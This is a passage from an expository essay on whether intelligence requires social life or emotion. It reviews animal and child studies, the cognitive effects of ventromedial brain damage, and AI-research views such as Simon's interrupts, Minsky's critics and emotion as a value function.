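Better evidence that social life promotes intelligence comes from comparisons within a single species. In 2018 Benjamin Ashton and colleagues gave wild Australian magpies four tests of learning, memory and self-control that did not involve other birds. Magpies from larger groups did better. Repeated tests of young birds showed that the difference appeared as they grew up, so it may come from living in a large group and not just from inherited ability.

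### A model of the human brain

Comparing species can't easily show why one lineage's brain tripled in size. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead built a mathematical model of a female who divides her energy among her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it lets her acquire skills that bring in energy. She gets that energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The researchers ran the model with every mix of challenges and looked for the one that produced the brain and body of a modern human.

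The best mix of challenges was 60% alone against nature, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between pairs and practically no competition between individuals. These figures are shares of the challenges that the female faces, and they don't measure how much each type contributed to the human brain. In this mix, the ecological challenges made brains larger and the social ones made them smaller. Cooperation shrank them because an individual with a skilful partner can manage with a brain that needs less energy.

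Humphrey's race between rivals does occur in the model, but it often stops. When everyone else is also clever, energy becomes so hard to get that individuals do better by breeding early than by growing a bigger brain. Humphrey's argument requires further brain growth to keep bringing a net benefit, which it often doesn't in this model.

González-Forero and Gardner call their model an illustrative starting point. The anthropologist Richard McElreath admired the method, but noted in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018) that the model leaves out cultural change and has no clear bearing on other species. In a later version, described in González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, selection favours fertility rather than large brains, which evolve as a by-product because the two are linked in development. That version gets the final brain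 sizes of several extinct human species about right, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles admit that Neanderthals reach theirs much too early and that *Homo habilis* reaches its own through unrealistic swings.

Culture could play a part in both versions. In the 2018 model, human-sized brains appeared only if young individuals kept benefiting from learning as their skill grew. Someone who would soon run out of easy discoveries on her own can keep learning for years from the skilled adults around her.

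### The cultural version

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are especially good at learning from one another, and most of our other abilities follow from that. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the hypothesis by giving ten physical tasks and six social tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between cups, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

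| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees and orangutans | 68% and 59% | 33–36% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. If humans simply had more general ability, the children should have done better on both. Critics, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, objected that the experimenters were all human, so the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. The apes were also older, and human physical reasoning may just mature later. Still, the results fit the idea that toddlers start out especially good at learning from people and develop their other abilities later.

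In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. No capuchin reached it. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children copied and taught each other, and some gave away the stickers they had won. This is one of the few experiments in which something like caring, as well as understanding, was associated with better problem solving. But the experiment doesn't show that caring caused the success, since a selfish child can learn just as much by closely watching a generous one.

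### The octopus

Octopuses have hardly any social life, but they have about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog has in its cortex. They open jars, and some carry halves of coconut shells to hide in later. Most octopuses and their relatives also live for less than two years. In 2019 Piero Amodio and colleagues proposed that these animals became intelligent because their ancestors lost their hard outer shells. In their view, this exposed the animals to predators but made it easier to hunt in new places, and flexible behaviour helped with both.

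Octopuses are not entirely solitary. Divers have found sites in Australia where many octopuses live close together, and some octopuses hunt alongside fish. But nobody has found octopuses living in the stable groups and forming the long relationships that the social hypothesis relies on. An octopus can't learn from its mother either, since she usually dies around the time the eggs hatch.

A defender of Humphrey's argument can partly rescue it. An octopus that changes colour to escape a fish also faces an animal that reacts to it, and predators and prey can drive each other to greater cleverness just as rivals can. This version of the argument requires opponents, but they needn't belong to the same species or society.

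The octopus therefore shows that a good deal of flexible intelligence can evolve without social life, but not that human-level intelligence can. Humans are the only species on Earth to have built telescopes, and they are very social, but so are many less intelligent species. One case is too few to tell whether a solitary lineage could have got that far with more time or longer lives.

### Why history isn't enough

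Even if social life did make our ancestors intelligent, intelligence may no longer depend on it. Robinson Crusoe didn't become stupid in the years he spent alone before Friday arrived. The octopus, which is mostly solitary, is also some evidence that other pressures can produce intelligence.

An engineer doesn't have to repeat evolution's route. The route matters so much in biology because evolution can only keep changes that help an animal right away, or at least don't hurt it much. An engineer can build memory and planning into a machine directly. Any mind with those abilities might also have social ones, but that is a claim about how minds work, and fossils and monkey brains are weak evidence for it.

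### Is intelligence social by nature?

In *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, Paquette (2020) argues, as a claim about how minds work, that intelligence emerges from social interaction. One of his arguments is that words have no meaning in themselves. A book in Chinese is useless to a reader until someone who knows the language explains what the words mean, so he concludes that a system can't acquire any knowledge just by processing a lot of data.

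Language models are a difficult case for this argument because they learn mostly by predicting text, yet they can translate Chinese. Paquette could say that they don't really understand it, because in his view understanding also requires experience through the senses. But general intelligence is about what a system can achieve. Paquette also defines "social" too broadly, counting a single neuron as an agent and the signals between neurons as interaction between agents. By that definition every brain is a society, even the brain of someone who lives alone, so the claim is no longer about living among others.

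A more modest and more plausible claim is that human ability comes largely from cumulative culture, the stock of knowledge that people inherit, improve and pass on until it exceeds what anyone could invent alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with Robert Burke and William Wills, who set out to cross Australia in 1860 and starved the next year in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. They were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but nobody had taught them how to live there.

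Language models depend on the same inheritance, because they learned from text that an enormous number of people wrote. They needed a society to produce that text, but they didn't have to live in it, just as a reader can learn geometry from Euclid without having met him. Culture may also be necessary partly because lives are short. A being that lived for ten thousand years and forgot very little might accumulate a lot of knowledge by itself, though it couldn't learn from mistakes that others made and it didn't.

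Machines can learn some narrow skills without records of what humans have done. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its opponent always improved as fast as it did, as in the race Humphrey described, except that the program competed only with itself. Nobody has produced a general intelligence in this way, perhaps because the real world doesn't supply explicit rules and a score.

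### Reasoning as an argument among voices

Social life might still explain reasoning in particular. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for exchanging and criticising arguments, and people do often reason better together. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. 75% of the groups solved it, compared with 9% of the students working alone. People who reason well alone may do so by debating with themselves.

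*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems do something similar. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including a close relative of each. Another AI model then judged whether the text showed signs of conversation. With the problem and the length of the text held constant, DeepSeek-R1's text was 35 percentage points more likely than its relative's to contain questions followed by answers, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46, 38 and 34 points, and its text was also 29 points more likely to set perspectives against each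 other. In one chemistry problem, the judging model found five "voices", including a sceptic who kept checking the others' assumptions.

These figures show that reasoning models write more conversationally. To find out whether this helps them, Kim and colleagues examined a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found an internal pattern that becomes active at words like "Oh!", where a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. They then strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which one has to reach a target number by arithmetic. (From 25, 30, 3 and 4, one can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The model's accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

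That is a large effect, but it may not be a social one. People say "Oh!" and "wait" when they notice a mistake, even when they are alone. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work nearly six more times per problem. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar strategies account for only part of the gain. But strengthening a conversational pattern chosen at random improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. And when they suppressed the surprise pattern, making the text flat and declarative, accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. If the model's accuracy depended mostly on the debate, one would expect a bigger loss.

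They also trained small models to play Countdown. A model rewarded only for correct answers in the required format began to question itself and to set approaches against each other, and its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. In a further test, they first taught some models from written dialogues and others from monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group reached 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. With a different base model, the results after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. This is the paper's best evidence that the conversational form helps. But all these models had already read a vast amount of human conversation, so dialogue may simply be a familiar way to consider alternatives. A mind that had never read conversation might consider alternatives in some other way.

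Debates between copies of a model have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which several copies criticised one another's answers over a few rounds and reached more accurate ones. It also cites a study in which using different models as debaters was critical for performance. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) found very little gain from the standard debate method. Copies often dropped a correct answer for another's wrong but confident one, as members of human committees also do. With three copies of one small model, this happened in 28% of debates.

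A debate between voices in a single chain of thought is easier than dealing with other individuals. The voices share one memory and one problem, so there is no need to guess what another voice is hiding or whether it will keep its word. A mind could have such debates without ever meeting anyone.

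## What happens to people's decisions when emotion is damaged?

Nobody seems to have found a person without any emotions, but neurologists have studied people who lost some of theirs. Many of these patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. The most famous of them appears in medical reports as EVR and in *Descartes' Error*, Antonio Damasio's 1994 book, as Elliot. (Ilya Sutskever, a prominent AI researcher, has used a case like Elliot's to discuss what machine learning lacks.)

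### Elliot

Elliot was 35 when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain, and the operation damaged the ventromedial region on both sides. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he had until then been prudent and responsible in his personal and professional life. Afterwards he divorced twice and went into business ventures that ended in bankruptcy. Damasio and Paul Eslinger, who described the case in 1985, reported that he could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant. He would compare the seating plans and menus, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

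Elliot's measured intelligence was superior, so some people concluded that he was malingering. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), lists other abilities that tested as normal: working memory, attention, making rough estimates, switching between rules and judging which of two events was more recent. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes the same pattern in other patients with this kind of damage. Their language and logic are normal, and in the laboratory they can still draw on what they know about social life. In test sessions, Elliot could think of plenty of ways to handle an awkward social situation and foresee where each might lead. Damasio recalls that after one of these sessions, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

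Damasio did find that the patients had lost some of their emotion. He and his colleagues showed people pictures and measured their skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy people, and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, reacted to scenes of mutilation and social catastrophe but hardly at all to landscapes. The ventromedial patients did not react to the upsetting pictures. They responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, which showed that their sweat glands worked.

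Elliot could no longer manage his working life or pick a place for dinner, although his IQ suggests that he was as intelligent as before. General intelligence has to include more than what tests measure. The tests didn't detect these problems because the examiner sets the goal and usually the options too.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is that Elliot had lost access to signals that help other people decide. He calls them somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. They work roughly like this:

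1. A business partner cheats you, and your body reacts. Your heart races and your stomach tightens.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. Years later someone offers you a similar deal, and the link brings the state back. Either your body really changes again, or the brain imitates the change without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
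4. The state marks the deal as bad before you have worked through its pros and cons. You may notice this as a bad feeling, or it may influence you without your noticing.
5. You then reason about the options that are left.

In this account, people still reason, but emotion leaves them less to work out. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and a person has to compare them by logic alone. Damasio expects such a person to decide slowly and often badly, or else to give up and choose on impulse. Elliot's evenings in the car outside restaurants fit the slow pattern, and his business ventures perhaps fit the impulsive one.

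### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa needed a test that these patients would fail, so the researchers came up with a card game. The player gets a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and faces four decks that look the same. Every card from decks A and B pays 100 dollars, and every card from C and D pays 50, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player turns over 100 cards, one at a time, without knowing when the game will end.

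| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | five, totalling 1,250 | −250 | −25 |
| B | 1,000 | one of 1,250 | −250 | −25 |
| C | 500 | five, totalling 250 | +250 | +25 |
| D | 500 | one of 250 | +250 | +25 |

Eighty cards from A and B would therefore wipe out the whole loan. The sums are simple on paper but hard to do during the game. Damasio asked people with superior memories and IQs to keep track aloud, and he reports that even they could not give the net result for each deck.

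Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, gave the task to 44 healthy people and six ventromedial patients. The healthy players tried all four decks, then gradually moved to C and D, settling on them by about halfway. The patients kept preferring A and B until they had lost the loan and had to borrow more. Healthy people did better when they played again, but Elliot played several times and never improved.

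Two years later, in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1996) recorded the skin conductance of seven patients and 12 healthy players during the game. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money. The healthy players soon began to react before choosing as well, and more strongly when about to take a card from a bad deck. The patients never reacted before choosing. The somatic marker hypothesis predicts this pattern.

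In a third experiment, in 1997, the Iowa researchers stopped the game every ten cards to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players started to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, while they still said they had no idea. Three healthy players never worked out the game but still played well, while three patients worked it out and kept choosing badly.

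### What did the players know?

The 1997 experiment depends on the healthy players not knowing which decks were bad. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected that the Iowa researchers had asked vague questions and so missed much of what the players knew. They asked 20 healthy players detailed questions. Those who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and they identified the better decks more reliably than they chose them. Another 20 players, asked the original vague questions, played just as well, so the detailed questions had not simply taught people the game.

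If players know this early that a deck is bad, their judgement may cause the sweating rather than result from it. The Iowa laboratory replied in 2005 that, under the hypothesis, emotional signals must assist thinking but need not be unconscious. Dunn and colleagues consider this a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to tell apart from other accounts of decision-making.

Later experiments have given Damasio's hypothesis little support. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioned players every ten cards and recorded their skin conductance. Most players had some knowledge of the decks by about the twentieth card. They played well, but their skin conductance did not differ before good and bad choices at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a different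 task, with payoffs that changed over time, and also failed to find support for the hypothesis in several tests.

Even when players sweat before choosing from certain decks, they may be responding to the size of the stakes. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had both the bigger wins and the bigger losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks, and chose them anyway. Damasio and his colleagues answered that a marker can signal a good option as well as a bad one. If so, sweating is much weaker evidence that the body was warning the player off.

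Other studies tested the body's role more directly. In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease, the nerves that control functions such as sweating and heart rate stop working. Six people with the disease played the card game better than healthy people, and people with spinal cord injuries at the neck played about as well as anybody else. A defender of the hypothesis can say that other signals still reached the brain, from the face or through hormones, or that the "as if" loop took over. Dunn and colleagues point out that nobody can block all these routes at once, so the hypothesis is very hard to disprove. Still, a being without a racing heart or a tight stomach would probably not be at much of a disadvantage in this game.

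### Unlearning a good thing

A simpler explanation for why the patients lose is that the bad decks in the original game start out well. The card-by-card payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* show that deck B has no penalty in its first eight cards, so a player who sticks to it is 800 dollars ahead before the ninth card costs 1,250. Deck A's running total doesn't fall below zero until the tenth card. Any sensible player will therefore prefer these decks at first and later have to switch away from them.

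Patients with ventromedial damage may have trouble changing their minds about decks that seem good at first, which is one of the alternative explanations that Dunn and colleagues consider. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the big penalties came early. Ventromedial patients then played about as well as healthy people. This is hard to explain if the patients lacked any emotional warning about the future, because the bad decks were still just as bad in the long run.

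The Iowa researchers had also tried a variant in which the better decks had high penalties at once and even higher rewards later. The patients did poorly on it too, and the researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future in general. But in this variant, too, the worse decks look better at first. The patients' normal scores on rule-switching tests don't settle the matter either, since giving up a sorting rule may be easier than giving up a deck that has been paying you.

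Other researchers think the damage affects how people value things. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, describe the view that the ventromedial cortex puts the value of very different options on one scale, so that a person can choose between, say, a concert and a new pair of shoes. If that scale were unstable, choices would become inconsistent. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. The patients' choices varied more than other people's, but they were still transitive, and in that respect rational. Someone who preferred a Picasso to a Monet and the Monet to a Rembrandt would also tend to prefer the Picasso to the Rembrandt. Unstable preferences might help explain why a patient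 would drive around all evening looking at restaurants.

These explanations count against the bodily part of Damasio's hypothesis, but they don't show that a mind can manage without emotion in the functional sense. Someone who notices that a deck has turned bad, or judges one restaurant better than another, is still evaluating a situation and changing what they do as a result.

### When the patients do better

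Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial prefrontal damage who drove to the laboratory on icy roads. Other drivers panicked when they hit a patch of ice, braked and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake on ice and drove across calmly. If fear can make people do the wrong thing, people with less of it should do better in some situations.

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this idea in 2005 in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*. Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds, choosing in each whether to keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. Investors lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails, so investing returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money. A player who always invests finishes with $25 on average and has only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

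The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage in brain areas involved in emotion (the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, or the right insular or somatosensory cortex) with 19 healthy people and seven patients with brain damage elsewhere. Each investment gains 25 cents on average, so we can calculate each group's expected final total from how often its members invested.

| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Expected final sum (dollars) | Actual final sum (dollars) |
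|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 24.19 | 25.70 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 22.88 | 22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 23.04 | 20.07 |

Luck explains part of the difference in earnings. The first group earned more than even a player who always invested would earn on average, and the patients with damage elsewhere had bad luck. The investment rates are more informative. All three groups began by investing often, but the healthy players and the patients with damage elsewhere became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing a toss. Each toss was independent of the last, so a loss was no reason to stop.

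The patients did not necessarily judge the odds better. Investing was the right choice in every round, so a person who would bet on anything would have done perfectly. All the patients in the first group had done poorly on the Iowa gambling task, in which the tempting gamble is the wrong one. A general willingness to take risks would explain both results. Shiv and colleagues also note that players knew the odds in the investment game but had to discover them in the Iowa task.

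A later experiment avoids both problems. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants had to learn which of two options was more likely to win and then decide how much to bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, although it was irrelevant. The patients did this less, so their bets were more rational. A taste for risk is a less likely explanation because doing well required betting the right amount, not just betting more.

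### Unfair offers

The ultimatum game provides evidence against seeing these patients as unemotional calculators who are good with explicit odds and bad with vague ones. In this game, as *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* explains, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money and was playing a single round would accept one dollar out of ten, because a dollar is better than nothing. But most people refuse offers below about 30% of the total, apparently because they resent them.

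In 2007 Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex play the ultimatum game. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, whereas they should have refused less often if the damage simply removed emotion. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review, attributes this higher refusal rate to an exaggerated response to unfairness.

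The same review contrasts this with how such patients answer moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and the only way to stop it is to push a fat man into its path. Most people recoil from pushing him, but ventromedial patients are more willing to endorse it, as one would expect of people who feel less horror. So the same kind of damage seems to make people less troubled by pushing the man but angrier about the dollar. According to the review, a simple change in emotional response probably can't explain both results, and the tasks also differed because players of the game stood to lose real money, while in the dilemmas they only had to say what ought to be done.

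In 2009 Laura Moretti and colleagues found that ventromedial patients refused unfair offers unusually often only when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later. When the cash was in front of them, they behaved like other people. Perhaps they feel about as insulted as anyone else would but are less tempted by money they can't see.

### From patients to other minds

Damasio's patients still have a lot of emotion, though they are often cited as evidence that reason cannot work without it. They react to loud noises and to losing money, and they turn down insulting offers. Damasio's own hypothesis predicts that the simplest responses, such as startle, will survive because they depend on other pathways in the brain. Elliot is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone with no emotions. Such a person might do much worse than he did, or might avoid problems caused by having an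 emotional system that only partly works.

Brain damage also rarely affects emotion alone. The ventromedial cortex seems to help people compare values and give up old preferences, and perhaps to understand social life. Damasio reports that his patients kept their social knowledge, but *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a study that included 20 patients with damage in the region, reports that such damage impairs it. If it does, some of the patients' social failures may come from misunderstanding people rather than from feeling too little.

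In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol argue that, on the evidence, somatic markers play little part in thinking up options or weighing them. The markers more likely help people to recognise that a decision is due, or to act once they have made it. This fits Elliot, who could list options and consequences but not settle on one, and the three card players who understood the game but kept losing. If Linquist and Bartol are right, a different kind of mind might use something other than emotion to prompt it to decide and act, such as a deadline.

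The larger difficulty is that all these patients have human brains. Human reasoning evolved in animals that already had emotions, and it may depend on them for that reason alone, just as a diesel lorry needs a fuel pump but an electric one doesn't. The little evidence there is suggests that people who lose the region early don't find another way to make decisions, even though, unlike Elliot, they haven't spent 35 years making them with an intact brain. Two people who suffered severe frontal damage early in life had major behavioural problems as adults. But they too were growing human brains with a part missing, so their cases don't show whether a brain grown or built to a design without that part would have the same problems.

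## Does every capable agent need something that does the work of emotion?

Some researchers avoid the limits of studying patients by treating the question as a design problem. They imagine an agent with several goals, limited time and incomplete knowledge, and ask what it would need in order to cope, whether it was an animal or a computer. They credit emotion with four main jobs:

- interrupting a plan when something urgent happens, as fear does when a car comes round the corner;
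- narrowing the options, as disgust does when someone passes over the mouldy bread without considering its merits;
- judging progress before the outcome is clear, as frustration does when a plan starts to go wrong;
- driving exploration, as curiosity and boredom do.

An agent that did none of these things would fail in most environments. The dispute is about whether doing them requires emotion.

### Interruptions

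In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and pursued only one goal at a time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that a theory of the mind as an information processor could accommodate both emotions and multiple goals. He assumed that the mind is a serial processor, which can do only a few things at once. Such a processor can still serve many goals by queuing them, as when a person finishes a letter before having lunch, or by giving each one a regular slot, as people do with sleep. It can also look for an action that meets several criteria together, as in Simon's example of a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by eating legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork, in a dinner jacket.

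Simon thought that an agent could work through a queue of goals without emotion, but that some goals can't wait. If getting out of the way of a lorry goes to the back of the queue, the agent will be killed before it reaches that goal. So an agent that faces unpredictable deadlines needs an interrupt system. Part of this system monitors for urgent events more or less continuously while the main work goes on. When it detects one, the system sets the current task aside and starts another. Simon identified this system with emotion. He thought that the racing heart and the feeling usually followed from the interruption, and he largely left them out of his theory.

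The theory explains some familiar facts. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice she can do both, and she gets less flustered. Other people provoke a lot of emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings, and an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict them better. If an alarm keeps going off, it can interrupt the response it triggered, which is roughly what happens in a panic. On this account, a being that could foresee nearly everything would have very little emotion, though it would still need to watch for what it couldn't foresee.

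The argument for interrupts is strong. Even a mind with thousands of parallel processes, one assigned to each danger, would usually have to break off what it was doing, because those processes would share one body, and a body can't run in two directions at once. Simon also points out that parallel processes that depend on one another need a coordinator, which has to work serially.

It is less clear that an interrupt system counts as emotion. A laptop has an interrupt system if it constantly monitors its battery and pauses a film to save files when the charge is almost gone, but nobody thinks the laptop is afraid.

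Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, similarly traced emotions to interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, even in imagination, it can disturb processes that other motives have started. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, has said that many readers misread the paper as claiming that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, explained that an intelligent agent with limited resources and changing motives needs mechanisms that can "incidentally" produce emotional states. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, added that a by-product of something necessary need not be necessary itself. For example, a household doesn't need the false alarms that burnt toast sometimes sets off, even if it needs a smoke alarm sensitive enough to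 catch every fire early.

Simon and Sloman therefore recommend much the same design, but Simon calls the interrupt mechanism itself emotion, while Sloman uses the word only for states that the mechanism can produce. Sloman also thinks that a more or less disembodied mind could have some of these states, such as excitement at the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery. Nausea would require a body or a simulation of one, and feeling any emotion would require further self-monitoring mechanisms.

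### Narrowing the options and changing course

An agent that considered every possible plan would never act. Ten options at each of ten steps already make ten billion plans. *Spock’s Dirty Little Secret*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the argument that emotions make reasoning possible by limiting it. This is close to Damasio's idea that bodily signals rule out bad options before deliberation begins.

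Simon's paper contains a simpler solution. He lists four rules under which an agent stops searching when it has reached the goal, found something good enough, used up a fixed amount of time, or tried a set of methods that all failed. He calls the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but a timer is enough to implement impatience. These rules don't help an agent decide which options to look at first. For that, it needs some estimate of which are promising.

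Marvin Minsky doubted that machines could be intelligent without emotions. *Emotion*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, argues that any goal will eventually conflict with others if it lasts long enough. Minsky once kept himself awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. He says that using the anger this aroused was as rational as using a stick to reach something. He thought that a long-term project needs some defence against competing interests, and that machines able to alter themselves would need elaborate checks and balances. Otherwise they might do one thing for ever or wander aimlessly.

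Persistent goals need protection from competing ones, but emotion is necessary for this only when nothing else is available. That may often be the case for a tired person, although Minsky could also have drunk coffee to keep working. An engineer could protect a goal with a scheduler that reserves two hours for the problem and ignores other requests unless they are urgent.

In *Thinking*, a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky (2005) describes how a mind might change its approach when it gets stuck. "Critics" recognise types of obstacle, and "selectors" then switch on a suitable way to think. The mind might reason by analogy if a problem looks familiar, divide the problem into parts if it is too hard, or ask someone for help if nothing works. Minsky also includes anger and impatience among these responses, since a flash of either can get a mind past a complicated problem. When the critics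 make large enough changes, we call the result an emotional state. A person's emotions would keep changing if too many critics were active, and the person would be stuck in one state if none were.

Minsky gives a good argument that a versatile mind has to notice when a method isn't working and try another. But most of the methods on his list, such as dividing a problem into parts, are not emotions, and he doesn't show that a mind with only those methods would fail.

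The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the stronger claim that some form of emotion must arise in any mind that sees itself as having something like free will. He defines an emotion as a mental state that doesn't arise through a feeling of will and often comes with bodily changes. He says human emotions such as rage and lust are particular variations, but any intelligent system with finite computing resources is bound to experience some happiness and pain. He thinks *Star Trek*'s Spock is possible, because Spock has emotions and keeps them from controlling him, but Data, the emotionless android in a later series, probably isn't.

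Goertzel is probably right that no finite mind can deliberately choose every state it gets into. But by his definition, a tune stuck in one's head could count as an emotion. The much more interesting claim that every such mind must have happiness and pain doesn't follow from the definition, because a mind could have many states it didn't choose that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

### Emotions as a value function

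In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder and Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man then took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. When Patel asked what the machine-learning equivalent of emotion was, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

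A value function estimates how much future reward an agent can expect from a given situation. This is especially useful when results come late. A chess player who carelessly loses a piece knows at once that he has made a mistake. Someone who learned only from the results of whole games would have to finish the game, and even then wouldn't know which move was the mistake. Sutskever says that companies mostly train reasoning models in this slow way. The model takes thousands of steps, a grader scores the final answer, and that score becomes the training signal for every step.

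A common way to learn a value function is to adjust each estimate towards the one that comes after it. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \, [\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the current situation, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next one, and $r$ is the reward the agent gets on the way. The discount, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate, $\alpha$, determines how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted next value, minus the current value.

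Suppose an agent is trying to prove a theorem and will get a reward of 10 if it succeeds. It starts on an approach that it values at 6, then finds a case that the approach can't handle, and it values this situation at 2. It has received no reward yet, so $r = 0$. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the approach drops by 0.42, to 5.58. The agent will be slightly less inclined to start that way next time, and it has learned this without finishing the proof or giving up on it. If it had instead found a shortcut to a situation it valued at 9, the error would have been +2.1 and the value of the approach would have risen to 6.21.

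The −4.2 error resembles disappointment, and the +2.1 error resembles a pleasant surprise. Brains seem to compute similar errors. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive, much as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that animals learn from prediction errors, but it doesn't show whether a prediction error is an emotion.

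Sutskever thinks that emotions are useful partly because they are simple. A complicated guide might do better in the conditions it was made for, but a simple one works fairly well in many different conditions. He gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without a teacher marking every turn, because she can sense how badly she is doing. He also admits that simple guides can mislead, as hunger does (if it counts as an emotion) when people are surrounded by food.

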